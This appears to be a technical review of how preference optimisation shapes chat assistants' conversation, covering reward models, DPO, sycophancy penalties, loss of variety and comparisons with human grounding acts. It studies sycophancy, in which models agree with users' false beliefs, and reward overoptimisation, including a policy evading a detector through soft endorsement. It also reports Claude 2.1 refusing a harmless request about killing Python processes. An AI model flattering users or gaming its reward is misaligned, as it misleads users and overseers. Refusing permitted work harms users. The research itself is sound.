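# Side effects of preference optimisation on how dialogue models converse

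## How preference optimisation works and what its effects are measured against

Preference optimisation is a stage in the training of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect comparisons in which a person or another model has picked the better of two replies to the same message, then adjust the assistant to produce more replies of the preferred kind. They do this after the model has learned language from a large body of text and learned to answer requests by imitating examples. People generally like the resulting assistants better. But raters choose between whole replies, which differ in length and tone as well as accuracy, so training can strengthen habits that nobody meant to strengthen. A side effect is a change that preference optimisation causes but its designers did not intend. In conversation, the suspected side effects include fewer questions to check what the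 user means, longer answers, more agreement with users who are wrong, more confidence than the facts allow, and less variety.

### From web text to an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text taken mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, does not produce a model that converses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then continues with fragments of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights.

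Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but on example conversations in which only the tokens of the assistant's replies count towards the loss. It learns to answer and then stop. It cannot learn from this training that one acceptable reply is better than another, because each example shows a single reply to copy.

InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, is the historical template for collecting and using comparisons between replies. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 40 hired contractors wrote example replies for about 13,000 training prompts. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. A last set of 31,000 prompts needed no human labels because a second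 model graded the replies. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to guess what the customers wanted. Two contractors agreed on the better reply about 73% of the time. They put helpfulness first when ranking replies for training, but the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the training signal and the test had slightly different targets.

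### Turning comparisons into a score

The grading model is the reward model. To make one, developers usually take the supervised model, remove the final layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply. They then fit those numbers to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that reply A beats reply B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

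P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. A difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Training minimises −log P for the reply the rater chose. In the first example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, and training adjusts the scores more if the rater picked B.

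A reply's reward is meaningful only in comparison with the reward of another reply to the same prompt, because adding ten points to every score would change nothing. The reward also combines all the raters' reasons into a single number, so it cannot be used to tell whether a reply scored well because it is correct or because it is long and friendly.

Ouyang and colleagues checked how well such a score predicts the choices of new raters. They split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose choices were in the training data. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other.

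### Optimising against the score

In the usual vocabulary the model in training is the policy: a probability distribution over the replies it might give to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score highly on the reward model while staying fairly close to where it started. For each prompt it seeks the policy π that maximises

average reward of π's replies − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

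where π₀ is the starting point, normally the supervised model. KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another: here it is the average, over replies that the new policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each reply has become. A reply ten times as likely as before enters that average as log 10, or about 2.3.

The number β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β means a smaller penalty for a given divergence, so training pushes harder towards reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) write the objective this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, multiply the penalty by β instead, as do Ouyang and colleagues, so in their formulas a larger β means less pressure. Here a larger β always means more pressure.

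Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps the policy's replies similar to the supervised model's. The reward model learned from replies of that kind, and its scores become unreliable for text that looks very different. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximise reward could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

In theory, the objective has an exact solution, in which each reply's starting probability is multiplied by e^(β × reward) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the supervised model is equally likely to give either of two replies and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, the optimised policy gives the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. The same calculation makes any trait that high-scoring replies happen to share more common.

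There are too many possible replies to list and reweight each one, so developers approximate the solution in one of several ways. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which the policy generates replies to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in replies that scored better than expected and lowers it for tokens in replies that scored worse. PPO is designed to keep each update small, and the updated policy generates new replies for the next round.

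Best-of-N involves no training of the policy. The system draws N replies from the starting model, scores them, and returns the one with the highest reward. N sets the optimisation pressure, as β does, so choosing the best of 64 replies applies more pressure than choosing the best of 4. Researchers like the method because they can see what a reward model favours without the expense of a training run or the risk of one going wrong. Shapira and colleagues point out that their formula for best-of-N describes the procedure exactly, while the formula for RLHF describes an ideal that PPO only approaches. Lambert notes that PPO typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does.

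Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution above and turned it round. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then the reward can be read off the policy:

r(reply) = (1/β) × log(π(reply) / π₀(reply)) + a constant for the prompt

This is the implicit reward. A reply has a high implicit reward if the policy is more likely to give it than the starting model is. The constant is the same for both replies in a comparison, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards, and the comparisons can then train the policy directly. If training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward at β = 1 is log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that the chosen reply beats the rejected one. At β = 2 the same shift gives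 only 67%, so the policy has to move further from the starting model to fit the same comparison.

DPO takes less compute than PPO because it doesn't generate new replies during training. It has the same objective and uses the same kind of comparison, so a policy trained with DPO can also learn any preference that recurs across the comparisons.

### How developers do it in 2026

The InstructGPT recipe is now one part of a longer process. In the September 2026 edition, Lambert describes models that go through many rounds of training, and recipes that train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Companies with the leading models do not publish full details of their training, which limits what outsiders can say about any particular assistant.

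AI raters now do much of the judging, though human data is still used. According to Lambert, a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisier but less biased than AI judgements. This difference matters for side effects because noise tends to average out over many comparisons, but if a rater model is biased towards long answers, that bias affects all of its data.

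Developers also use written rubrics, lists of criteria for a particular prompt that an AI judge marks one by one. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the rubric for a request for five museum artefacts has hard rules (exactly five, each from a different culture) and softer principles, such as leaving out unnecessary detail. A rubric can explicitly reward or penalise a conversational habit if its author thought to include it.

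Automatically checked rewards do not use raters. A program runs the model's code against tests, or checks its answer to a mathematics problem against the known solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such checkers need problems with accessible correct answers. No comparable test exists for whether an assistant should have asked what the user meant before replying. For most of the conversational habits at issue, the reward signal still comes from a person's or a model's judgement.

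### Two baselines

A claim that an assistant asks too few questions needs a point of comparison. To test whether preference optimisation is the cause, researchers can compare the assistant with its supervised baseline, which is the same model after SFT and before preference optimisation. If both versions get the same prompts and sampling settings, any difference beyond chance must have arisen during preference optimisation.

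The supervised model is an imperfect baseline. Ouyang and colleagues chose their final supervised model partly for its score on the reward model, so some selection for preferred replies had happened before RLHF began. The problem is bigger in newer recipes. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that Lambert describes, draws much of its supervised data from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which had already been through preference optimisation. A model trained to imitate them probably picks up some of their manner. If so, comparing it with its own preference-optimised version would understate the total effect of preference optimisation across the whole chain of models.

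The human base rate is how often people do a given thing in the same conversational situation. Comparing an assistant with this rate shows whether it talks as people do, but not which stage of training caused any difference. Adding the supervised model as a second baseline helps separate the effect of preference optimisation from that of earlier training. In a hypothetical case, people ask a clarifying question after 20% of ambiguous requests, the supervised model after 12% and the optimised model after 4%. Preference optimisation would then account for eight of the 16 percentage points between the optimised model and people, and the other eight would predate it.

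Even then, 4% might be the right rate. An assistant has a different role from a friend or colleague, and it communicates in text rather than speech. It can answer two readings of an ambiguous request within seconds, where a person would save effort by asking which was meant. Saying "right" on the telephone shows the speaker that someone is still listening, but this is much less necessary in a text chat. People also differ. A doctor taking a history asks more questions than a clerk at an enquiry desk, so the result depends partly on which humans the model is compared with. A departure from the human rate is a reason to look for harm, such as answers to the wrong question or users having to repeat themselves, but does not establish it.

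Comparing a pretrained model with a released chat model is easy, but it is a poor guide to what caused the differences between them. Asked to complete the sentence about 2006, Tülu 3 405B replies in two tidy sentences where its pretrained base model rambled, but its further training included about a million supervised examples, about a million preference pairs and a round of training with automatically checked answers. The InstructGPT results give a rough sense of how misleading such a comparison can be. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a better prompt, with a few examples of following instructions, the figure fell to 71%, so some of the apparent gain from training came from getting answers in the right format. They also found that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as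 GPT-3 on tasks such as summarising a given text, but that difference likewise reflects SFT as well as RLHF.

A released product's replies depend on more than the model's training. In 2023 Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to kill all the Python processes on a server, apologising and saying that it should not recommend harming processes. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such refusals, because the system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) also shapes what an assistant says, and separate safety filters may intercept a request before it reaches the model.

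### Checking the reward model and checking the assistant

Developers can look for side effects before training the policy and again before release. Before training, they can give the reward model pairs of replies that differ in one habit, such as a direct answer and a clarifying question, and see which gets the higher score. This test takes little compute and can expose a bad incentive before any policy has learned from it. Before release, they can converse with the trained assistant and count how often each habit appears. This measures the behaviour users will see, but only after the compute for training has been spent, and developers cannot tell where a habit came from without a supervised baseline.

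The most common test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it scores the better reply higher. Liu and colleagues, whose survey is about reasoning tasks, warn that accuracy may not match how well the model performs in best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning. One reason is that training steers the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of reply that the test pairs never contained. Lambert recounts an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a set of comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They optimised a policy against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

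DPO has no separate reward model for developers to check before training. They can examine the preference comparisons or fit a reward model to them as a diagnostic, but DPO's implicit reward exists only after the policy has been trained.

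## Why optimising a reward changes habits nobody chose

Training that favours high-scoring replies also reinforces other traits those replies share, such as a flattering opening or the absence of a question. Shapira and colleagues derived a formula that predicts the size of this effect. They wanted to explain sycophancy, but the formula applies to any bounded measure of a reply, including its word count and whether it asks a question.

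### From rewards to frequencies

The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective. For a given prompt, the optimised policy gives each reply with probability

π(reply) = π₀(reply) × e^(β × reward) / Z

Call e^(β × reward) the reply's weight. Z, the rescaling factor, is the average weight of the starting model's replies to that prompt.

Now take a trait that a reply either has or lacks, and let g be 1 for replies with the trait and 0 for the rest. The trait's frequency under the starting model is the average of g. Its frequency under the optimised policy is the average of g × weight over the starting model's replies, divided by Z. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so subtracting the old frequency from the new one gives

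change in frequency = Cov(g, weight) / Z

Because Z is always positive, the trait becomes more frequent exactly when it covaries positively with the weight, that is, when replies with the trait have a higher average weight than replies without it. This holds whether the trait itself raised the reward or only tends to accompany something that did.

For a trait of this yes-or-no kind, the same result can take a more useful form. If a share p of the starting model's replies has the trait, and M₁ and M₀ are the average weights of replies with and without it, then

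change in frequency = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Equivalently, the odds of seeing the trait grow by a factor of M₁/M₀.

Suppose that 12% of the supervised model's replies to an ambiguous request ask a question, and that every reply with a question scores exactly 1 unit less than every reply without one. At β = 1, the odds of asking fall by a factor of e, so the share of replies that ask falls to about 4.8%. Suppose also that 30% of replies to a mistaken user agree with the mistake, and that agreeing earns 1 extra unit. The share that agree then rises to about 54%. The assistant would ask less than half as often and side with mistaken users more often than not, although nobody chose either change.

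The factor p(1 − p) is largest when half of the replies have the trait and close to zero when almost none or almost all do. The following illustration keeps β = 1 and a difference of 1 unit:

| Share of replies with the trait before | After, if the trait costs 1 unit | After, if the trait earns 1 unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 12% | 4.8% | 27% |
| 30% | 14% | 54% |
| 50% | 27% | 73% |
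| 99% | 97.3% | 99.6% |

Optimisation can only reweight replies that the starting model already gives. Shapira and colleagues note that if a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, it rarely agrees with a user's mistake, so there is almost no such agreement to amplify. This protection weakens as optimisation pressure grows. At β = 5, a trait that starts at 0.1% and adds 1 unit of reward reaches about 13%. Even a change of a fraction of a percentage point can be large relative to a trait's starting rate. The 0.1% trait in the table nearly triples or falls by almost two-thirds, which could matter for a rare but important habit such as asking a patient about allergies.

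### When the average reward is enough to predict the direction

Under weak pressure there is no need to average exponentials. For small β, the weight is approximately 1 + β × reward, and the result simplifies to

change in frequency ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

The reward gap is the mean reward of replies with the trait minus the mean reward of replies to the same prompt without it. Its sign determines whether the trait becomes more or less common. In the example about questions, this approximation predicts a fall of 1.06 percentage points at β = 0.1, close to the 1.02 given by the exact formula. At β = 1, it predicts a fall of 10.6 points when the true fall is 7.2, so it estimates the size of the change poorly under stronger pressure.

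The reward gap varies by prompt and can be positive or negative. Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that the gap favoured agreement for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Under weak optimisation pressure, whether agreement rises across a set of prompts depends on the covariance between reward and agreement for each prompt, averaged over the set.

Strong pressure can reverse the direction of the change, because weight grows exponentially with reward. Suppose that 30% of replies agree with a false claim and all score 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and 1% score 6. Agreement scores 0.94 higher on average. At β = 0.5 it rises from 30% to 37% of replies, as the average gap suggests. At β = 1 it falls to 19%, and at β = 2 it falls to 0.2%, because the few corrections with extreme scores then take nearly all the probability. If a few sycophantic replies have the extreme scores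 instead, agreement can rise even when corrections score higher on average. The extreme scores may be reward model errors. In that case the policy learns from those errors, a problem known as reward overoptimisation. A developer who checks only average scores can miss a reversal in either direction.

Best-of-N has its own version of the formula:

change in frequency = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is a reply's reward quantile, the share of the starting model's replies that score no higher. With N = 4, a reply at the median has a weight of 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5, so the system returns it half as often as the starting model would. It returns a reply at the 90th percentile 2.9 times as often.

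Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. If the 12% of replies that ask a question all rank below the rest, best-of-4 returns a question about 0.02% of the time, because all four drafts must contain one. If the 30% that agree with the user all rank at the top, it returns agreement 76% of the time. That figure is the same whether agreeing replies score 0.01 units higher or 10, whereas the size of the difference matters a great deal in RLHF. Scores for the two kinds of reply usually overlap in practice, which makes the shift smaller.

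The RLHF formula also assumes exact optimisation, with the best distribution of replies chosen separately for every prompt. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, and its training stops after a finite number of steps. A habit that raised the reward on some prompts may spread to prompts where it did not affect the reward, and the formula does not account for this.

### How raters' choices become a reward gap

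Optimisation amplifies a difference in reward but doesn't create one, so in RLHF the difference has to come from the comparisons between replies. To trace it, Shapira and colleagues look at mixed pairs, in which one reply endorses the user's false claim and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, cannot by themselves create a gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies.

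Their mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P(agreeing reply wins) / P(correction wins))

If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, and the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can fit any pattern of scores, then B equals the reward gap. Under these assumptions, if raters pick the agreeing reply 73% of the time in every mixed pair, B is 1, the gap that took agreement from 30% to 54% in the illustration. If they pick it only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2, but stronger optimisation, at β = 5, still takes agreement from 30% to 54%.

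Weak optimisation can make agreement rarer even when raters prefer it in most mixed pairs. This is because B averages log-odds, and a heavy defeat lowers the average far more than a narrow win raises it. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so obsequious that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed comparisons, but B is about −0.1, so agreement becomes rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close to 100% the overall win rate is, provided the rare losses are lopsided enough.

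Raters' choices need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula either. They may prefer one reply to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, a pattern that no set of single scores can reproduce. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four replies in which B is positive (0.32) but the best-fitting reward model gives agreement a slightly lower average score (by 0.07). They also show that a large enough bias rules this out. If the reward model's predicted win rates on mixed pairs are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the true and predicted rates lie between 10% and 90%, any B above about 0.22 guarantees that agreement gets a higher average score. The theorem does not cover sampling error from finite data.

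B can be positive even when raters don't lean towards one side of a debate, because they could favour responses that agree with the user, whichever view the user holds. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides would then leave the bias in place, and the reward model could learn that agreement is good in general.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour a reply that agrees with a user's false belief. They may find it kinder or more supportive without believing it, or they may share the false belief and think the reply is correct. The second reason leads to their author-coupling conjecture, which says that if people favour their own beliefs, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Thumbs-up buttons in a chat product work this way. InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged replies to prompts that customers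 had written, so a contractor would have favoured a customer's error only out of courtesy or because they happened to share it. The conjecture therefore predicts more sycophancy from thumbs-up buttons than from contractors' ratings. Having both the prompt writers and other people judge the same replies would test this directly, but Shapira and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Penalising agreement

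If developers cannot remove the bias from the comparisons, they could correct the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues look for the smallest correction that stops optimisation from increasing agreement with false claims. Among all the policies that agree no more often than the starting model, they pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF solution. They prove that there is exactly one such policy, and that developers can obtain it by subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing reply to the prompt:

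λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(M₁ / M₀))

In the simple illustration, where agreement earns exactly 1 unit, the penalty λ is 1 and the share of agreeing replies stays at 30%. The penalty doesn't change the ranking within each group, so a clear correction still outscores a muddled one by the same margin. In the example with rare extreme scores, λ is 0.65 at β = 0.5 and zero at β = 1, where agreement already falls without a penalty. A penalty equal to the average reward gap would be too large at both values of β.

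The penalty only preserves the supervised model's rate of agreeing with false claims, so if that model endorses 30% of them, the corrected one will too. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues propose a single λ that keeps the average rate of agreement unchanged. The penalty applies only to prompts that convey a false belief, so someone has to identify those prompts first.

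Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a similar penalty. They trained a linear probe, a small classifier, to recognise sycophantic replies from the reward model's internal activations. With about 400 labelled examples, it reached 94% accuracy on held-out ones. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward, after scaling the score to vary three-quarters as much across replies as the reward did. They set the penalty's weight by this rule of thumb, and the minimal formula would probably have given a different weight.

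In Papadatos and Freedman's test, the language model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems after the user said that they really liked the poem, said that they really disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 judged whether the comments for users with an opinion were more positive than the comment for a user who gave none. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when they disliked it. The replies were chosen by best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, with N up to 32 and UltraRM as the reward model. As N grew, the original reward made the comments more sycophantic and the penalised reward made them less so.

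These models date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how sycophantic assistants are in 2026. The experiment shows that a penalty can change the direction of the drift under best-of-N, but it did not include training a policy against the penalised reward or measuring whether the penalty made responses worse in other ways. Shapira and colleagues (2026) still leave to future work whether a minimal penalty keeps more of the benefits of preference optimisation than a cruder one.

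Unlike the first reward model, Starling-RM reduced sycophancy as N rose even when replies were selected with its original reward, and the penalty reduced it further. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that Starling-RM's entirely synthetic comparisons may lack direct human bias, or that the model may have been too small to learn to favour sycophancy. However, Starling-LM, a version of OpenChat-3.5 trained by reinforcement learning on this same reward model, was slightly more sycophantic than OpenChat-3.5. The direction of an effect in a best-of-N test may therefore not hold for a model trained on the same reward.

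All such penalties need a reliable way to detect agreement, and this is difficult to build. When Papadatos and Freedman trained a probe only on questions of opinion, it learned to penalise any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They had to add questions with known answers, where agreement counted as sycophantic only if the user was wrong. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, was also noisy. In a trial on 20 poems, it reversed its verdict 17.5% of the time when they swapped the order of the two comments, and 27.5% of the time when it reasoned step by step first. They therefore asked it twice, once in each order, and averaged the answers. A dedicated sentiment classifier did no better, rating "It's good, however it has flaws" as slightly more positive than "It's good".

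Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a reply can softly endorse that belief by accepting the question's framing. Such endorsement is hard to detect, and optimisation makes it harder. If a detector misses soft endorsement, a policy trained against that detector can replace open agreement with soft endorsement and keep the reward.

### When raters prefer familiar text

Loss of variety is harder to explain with a reward gap, because variety belongs to a set of replies and no single reply has or lacks it. Optimisation reduces variety to some extent even with perfect raters, since it moves probability towards the best replies. But it shouldn't make one joke crowd out another that is just as good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, offer an explanation for cases like this. They propose that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, which they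 call typicality bias, and they measure how typical a reply is by its probability under a language model. The reward then becomes

reward = usefulness + α × log π₀(reply)

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the exact solution multiplies each starting probability by e^(β × α × log π₀(reply)), which equals π₀(reply)^(αβ). The optimised policy is therefore proportional to

π₀(reply)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × usefulness)

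Zhang and colleagues write the exponent as 1 + α/β because their β, like that of Rafailov and colleagues, multiplies the KL penalty. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than one, and raising probabilities to such a power shifts probability from less likely replies to likelier ones. If the starting model tells three equally useful jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, an exponent of 2 changes the shares to 66%, 24% and 11%. An exponent of 5 changes them to 92%, 7% and 1%, so most users would hear the same joke.

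To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each reply separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and checked whether the more typical reply got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, and α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5 (both pretrained models without further training). An increase in relative typicality from one standard deviation below average to one above raised a reply's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one in 54–62% of pairs, but Zhang and colleagues could not control for correctness in those datasets.

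This is decent evidence that α is positive but weak evidence about its size. Two equally correct replies can differ in clarity or completeness, so a less probable reply may be rated lower because it is badly written. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For replies of 100 tokens, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 on the whole reply, which gives an exponent of about 1.006 at β = 1. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula would therefore greatly exaggerate the sharpening. The derivation also assumes that the model used to measure typicality is the same as the starting policy, but typicality was measured with a pretrained model, and RLHF normally starts from a supervised one.

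AI raters may not remove the bias. GPT-4 was the judge for one of the four datasets, and *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier work in which model judges favoured text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at successive stages of training in the 70B version of Tülu 3, released in late 2024. They had each version continue poems many times and scored how much the continuations differed in meaning, with 100% as the maximum. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, the model after supervised fine-tuning 20.8%, and the model after DPO, the preference optimisation stage, 10.8%. DPO roughly halved the variety left after supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning had already removed 24.6 of the 34.6 points lost, and a bias in preference comparisons cannot directly explain that part. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites later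 work that found that much of the loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) lists typicality bias as one of several proposed causes.

Prompting can recover much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a model whose replies have collapsed onto the most typical one will give the most typical joke when asked for a joke, but when asked for a distribution it will give a typical distribution, which contains several jokes. With this prompt, the DPO version of Tülu 3 kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 23.8% with an ordinary prompt. Across several models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. It uses more tokens per request, and smaller models sometimes write worse with it.

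Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, but the probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. Human raters scored how different two jokes were on a four-point scale. Jokes from ordinary prompts scored 1.83, compared with 2.93 for a plain request for a list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling had a clearer advantage over the list for poems (2.39 against 2.07). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers, and sometimes did worse.

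The prompt also doesn't fix the model's ordinary behaviour. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick evenly among several options, one per request, they picked the same option in more than 94% of requests, even though they could describe the right distribution when asked.

Models that lack variety are predictable conversation partners. Zhang and colleagues had models play someone being asked to donate to Save the Children, and compared the results with real dialogues between people. With the verbalized sampling prompt, the simulated donors resisted and changed their minds more like people do, and the amounts they gave were closer to the human distribution. GPT-4.1 with this prompt matched a smaller model trained on the human dialogues, but its replies were still more complex than people's.

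## How assistants' conversation compares with human conversation

A direct way to compare an assistant's conversation with a person's is to stop a real conversation partway, have a model write the next message, and compare it with the one the person wrote. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues did this in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). The models they tested are now outdated, but few later studies have compared models and people in such closely matched conversations.

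### The same history, two next messages

Shaikh and colleagues counted three kinds of grounding act, moves that build or check shared understanding. A clarifying question checks the meaning of something already said ("Did you mean...?"). A follow-up question shows that the speaker has understood and wants to know more. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", only signals understanding. Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps tell the two kinds of question apart, because it sounds natural before a follow-up but usually odd before a clarifying question.

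In one example, someone seeking support says that they are leaving for a new job and that their friends at work are upset about it. The human supporter says this can be awkward and asks whether they are happy about the new job. ChatGPT says it understands why they would feel down, then offers reassurance without asking any questions.

The conversations came from three English-language datasets, each with one participant in an expert role. In the first, crowdworkers who had taken a tutorial on emotional support helped other crowdworkers with a problem. The second consisted of online English lessons, and in the third, one crowdworker tried to persuade another to donate to charity. Shaikh and colleagues sampled 100 conversations from each dataset and cut them to that dataset's median length, which was 22 messages for support, 92 for lessons and 20 for persuasion.

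At each of the expert's turns, GPT-3.5 received the whole conversation so far with a short instruction, such as to role-play a therapist. The history always came from the human conversation, even where the model had just written something different, so the model and the expert faced the same situation at each turn. This also means the design cannot show whether an assistant that guessed wrongly would notice later and recover.

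GPT-4 then classified the human and generated messages. Two of the researchers had labelled a fifth of the conversations by hand, half for developing the classifier's prompt and half for testing it. Their labels agreed well (κ = 0.72). With examples in its prompt, GPT-4 reached an average F1 of 0.89 on the test conversations. F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. Clarifying questions had the lowest F1, 0.85, and the test set contained only five from the support conversations and two from the persuasion conversations.

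### How often assistants ask, and when

The base rate is the share of messages that contain a given act. It says nothing about timing, so Shaikh and colleagues also used Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sources agree beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a person and a model each ask a question in 20% of turns, at unrelated moments, their choices still match in 68% of turns, mostly because neither asks. This is the agreement expected by chance, so κ is zero. The figures below multiply κ by 100, as Shaikh and colleagues do.

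Frequency and κ, which measures agreement with humans on when to ask, can each mislead on their own. The open model Llama 7B asked clarifying questions in 3.01% of support turns, almost exactly the human 3.05%, but its κ with the human supporters was only 14. A model that never asks and one that asks at random moments both score zero on κ, so κ cannot distinguish them.

GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, produced fewer grounding acts than people in every combination of act and dataset:

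| Conversation | Act | GPT-3.5 | Human | κ × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Follow-up | 10.8% | 27.9% | 12 |
| Emotional support | Acknowledgement | 1.1% | 12.9% | 3 |
| Emotional support | Clarification | 0% | 3.05% | 0 |
| English lessons | Follow-up | 11.6% | 12.0% | 17 |
| English lessons | Acknowledgement | 5.7% | 16.6% | 18 |
| English lessons | Clarification | 0.6% | 3.8% | 0.4 |
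| Persuasion | Follow-up | 1.7% | 8.2% | 3 |
| Persuasion | Acknowledgement | 1.8% | 6.1% | 26 |
| Persuasion | Clarification | 0% | 0.3% | 0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that, overall, grounding acts were 77.5% less likely in the generated messages than in the human ones. The unweighted average of the nine relative falls in the table is about 73%, so the overall figure is roughly right, but the falls range from 4% to 100%. GPT-3.5 asked English learners follow-up questions about as often as their teachers did. In the persuasion conversations, people asked for clarification so rarely that the model's rate of zero is little evidence of a difference.

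Assistants are counted as giving fewer acknowledgements partly because their messages are longer. Shaikh and colleagues count an acknowledgement only if the message does nothing else, so ChatGPT's sympathetic opening in the example about the new job does not qualify. People in a live chat often send a message that says only "I understand", but an assistant that answers in paragraphs almost never does. Missing acknowledgements made up much of the overall gap. The researchers examined 160 support turns in which the person used a grounding act and the model did not. Among those they could categorise, 44% lacked an acknowledgement to show empathy, 39% lacked a follow-up question and 17% lacked a clarifying question, which is the act most likely to prevent an answer to the wrong problem.

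The model's agreement with the original supporters may also have been low because the supporters knew things that were not in the transcript. Shaikh and colleagues therefore recruited people who reported working as therapists or counsellors, and had two of them independently write the next message at each of 50 points in the support conversations, following the same instruction as the model. Their agreement with each other averaged about 37.5, with 36 for follow-ups, 29 for acknowledgements and 48 for clarifications.

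That is well above the model's agreement with the original supporters, but it also shows how much room for judgement there is. The follow-up score is consistent with both counsellors asking a follow-up at nine points and only one of them asking at 14. The clarification score is based on four questions in total, and is consistent with both counsellors asking for clarification at only one point. A stricter test would have compared the model with these counsellors at the same 50 points.

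Other OpenAI models of the period differed from ChatGPT. GPT-3.5-instruct, trained with an older procedure, asked follow-ups in 29.4% of support turns, about the human rate, with a κ of 22. GPT-4 asked them in 12.3% of turns, with a κ of 11. Both rarely acknowledged or clarified. So not all instruction-following models asked too few follow-up questions, even within one company.

### Telling the assistant to ask more

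If an assistant asks too few questions, a developer could instruct it to ask more. In a system prompt, Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to clarify ambiguities, ask follow-up questions and acknowledge what people say. They also told it to do this carefully, like a trained therapist, and not to overdo it.

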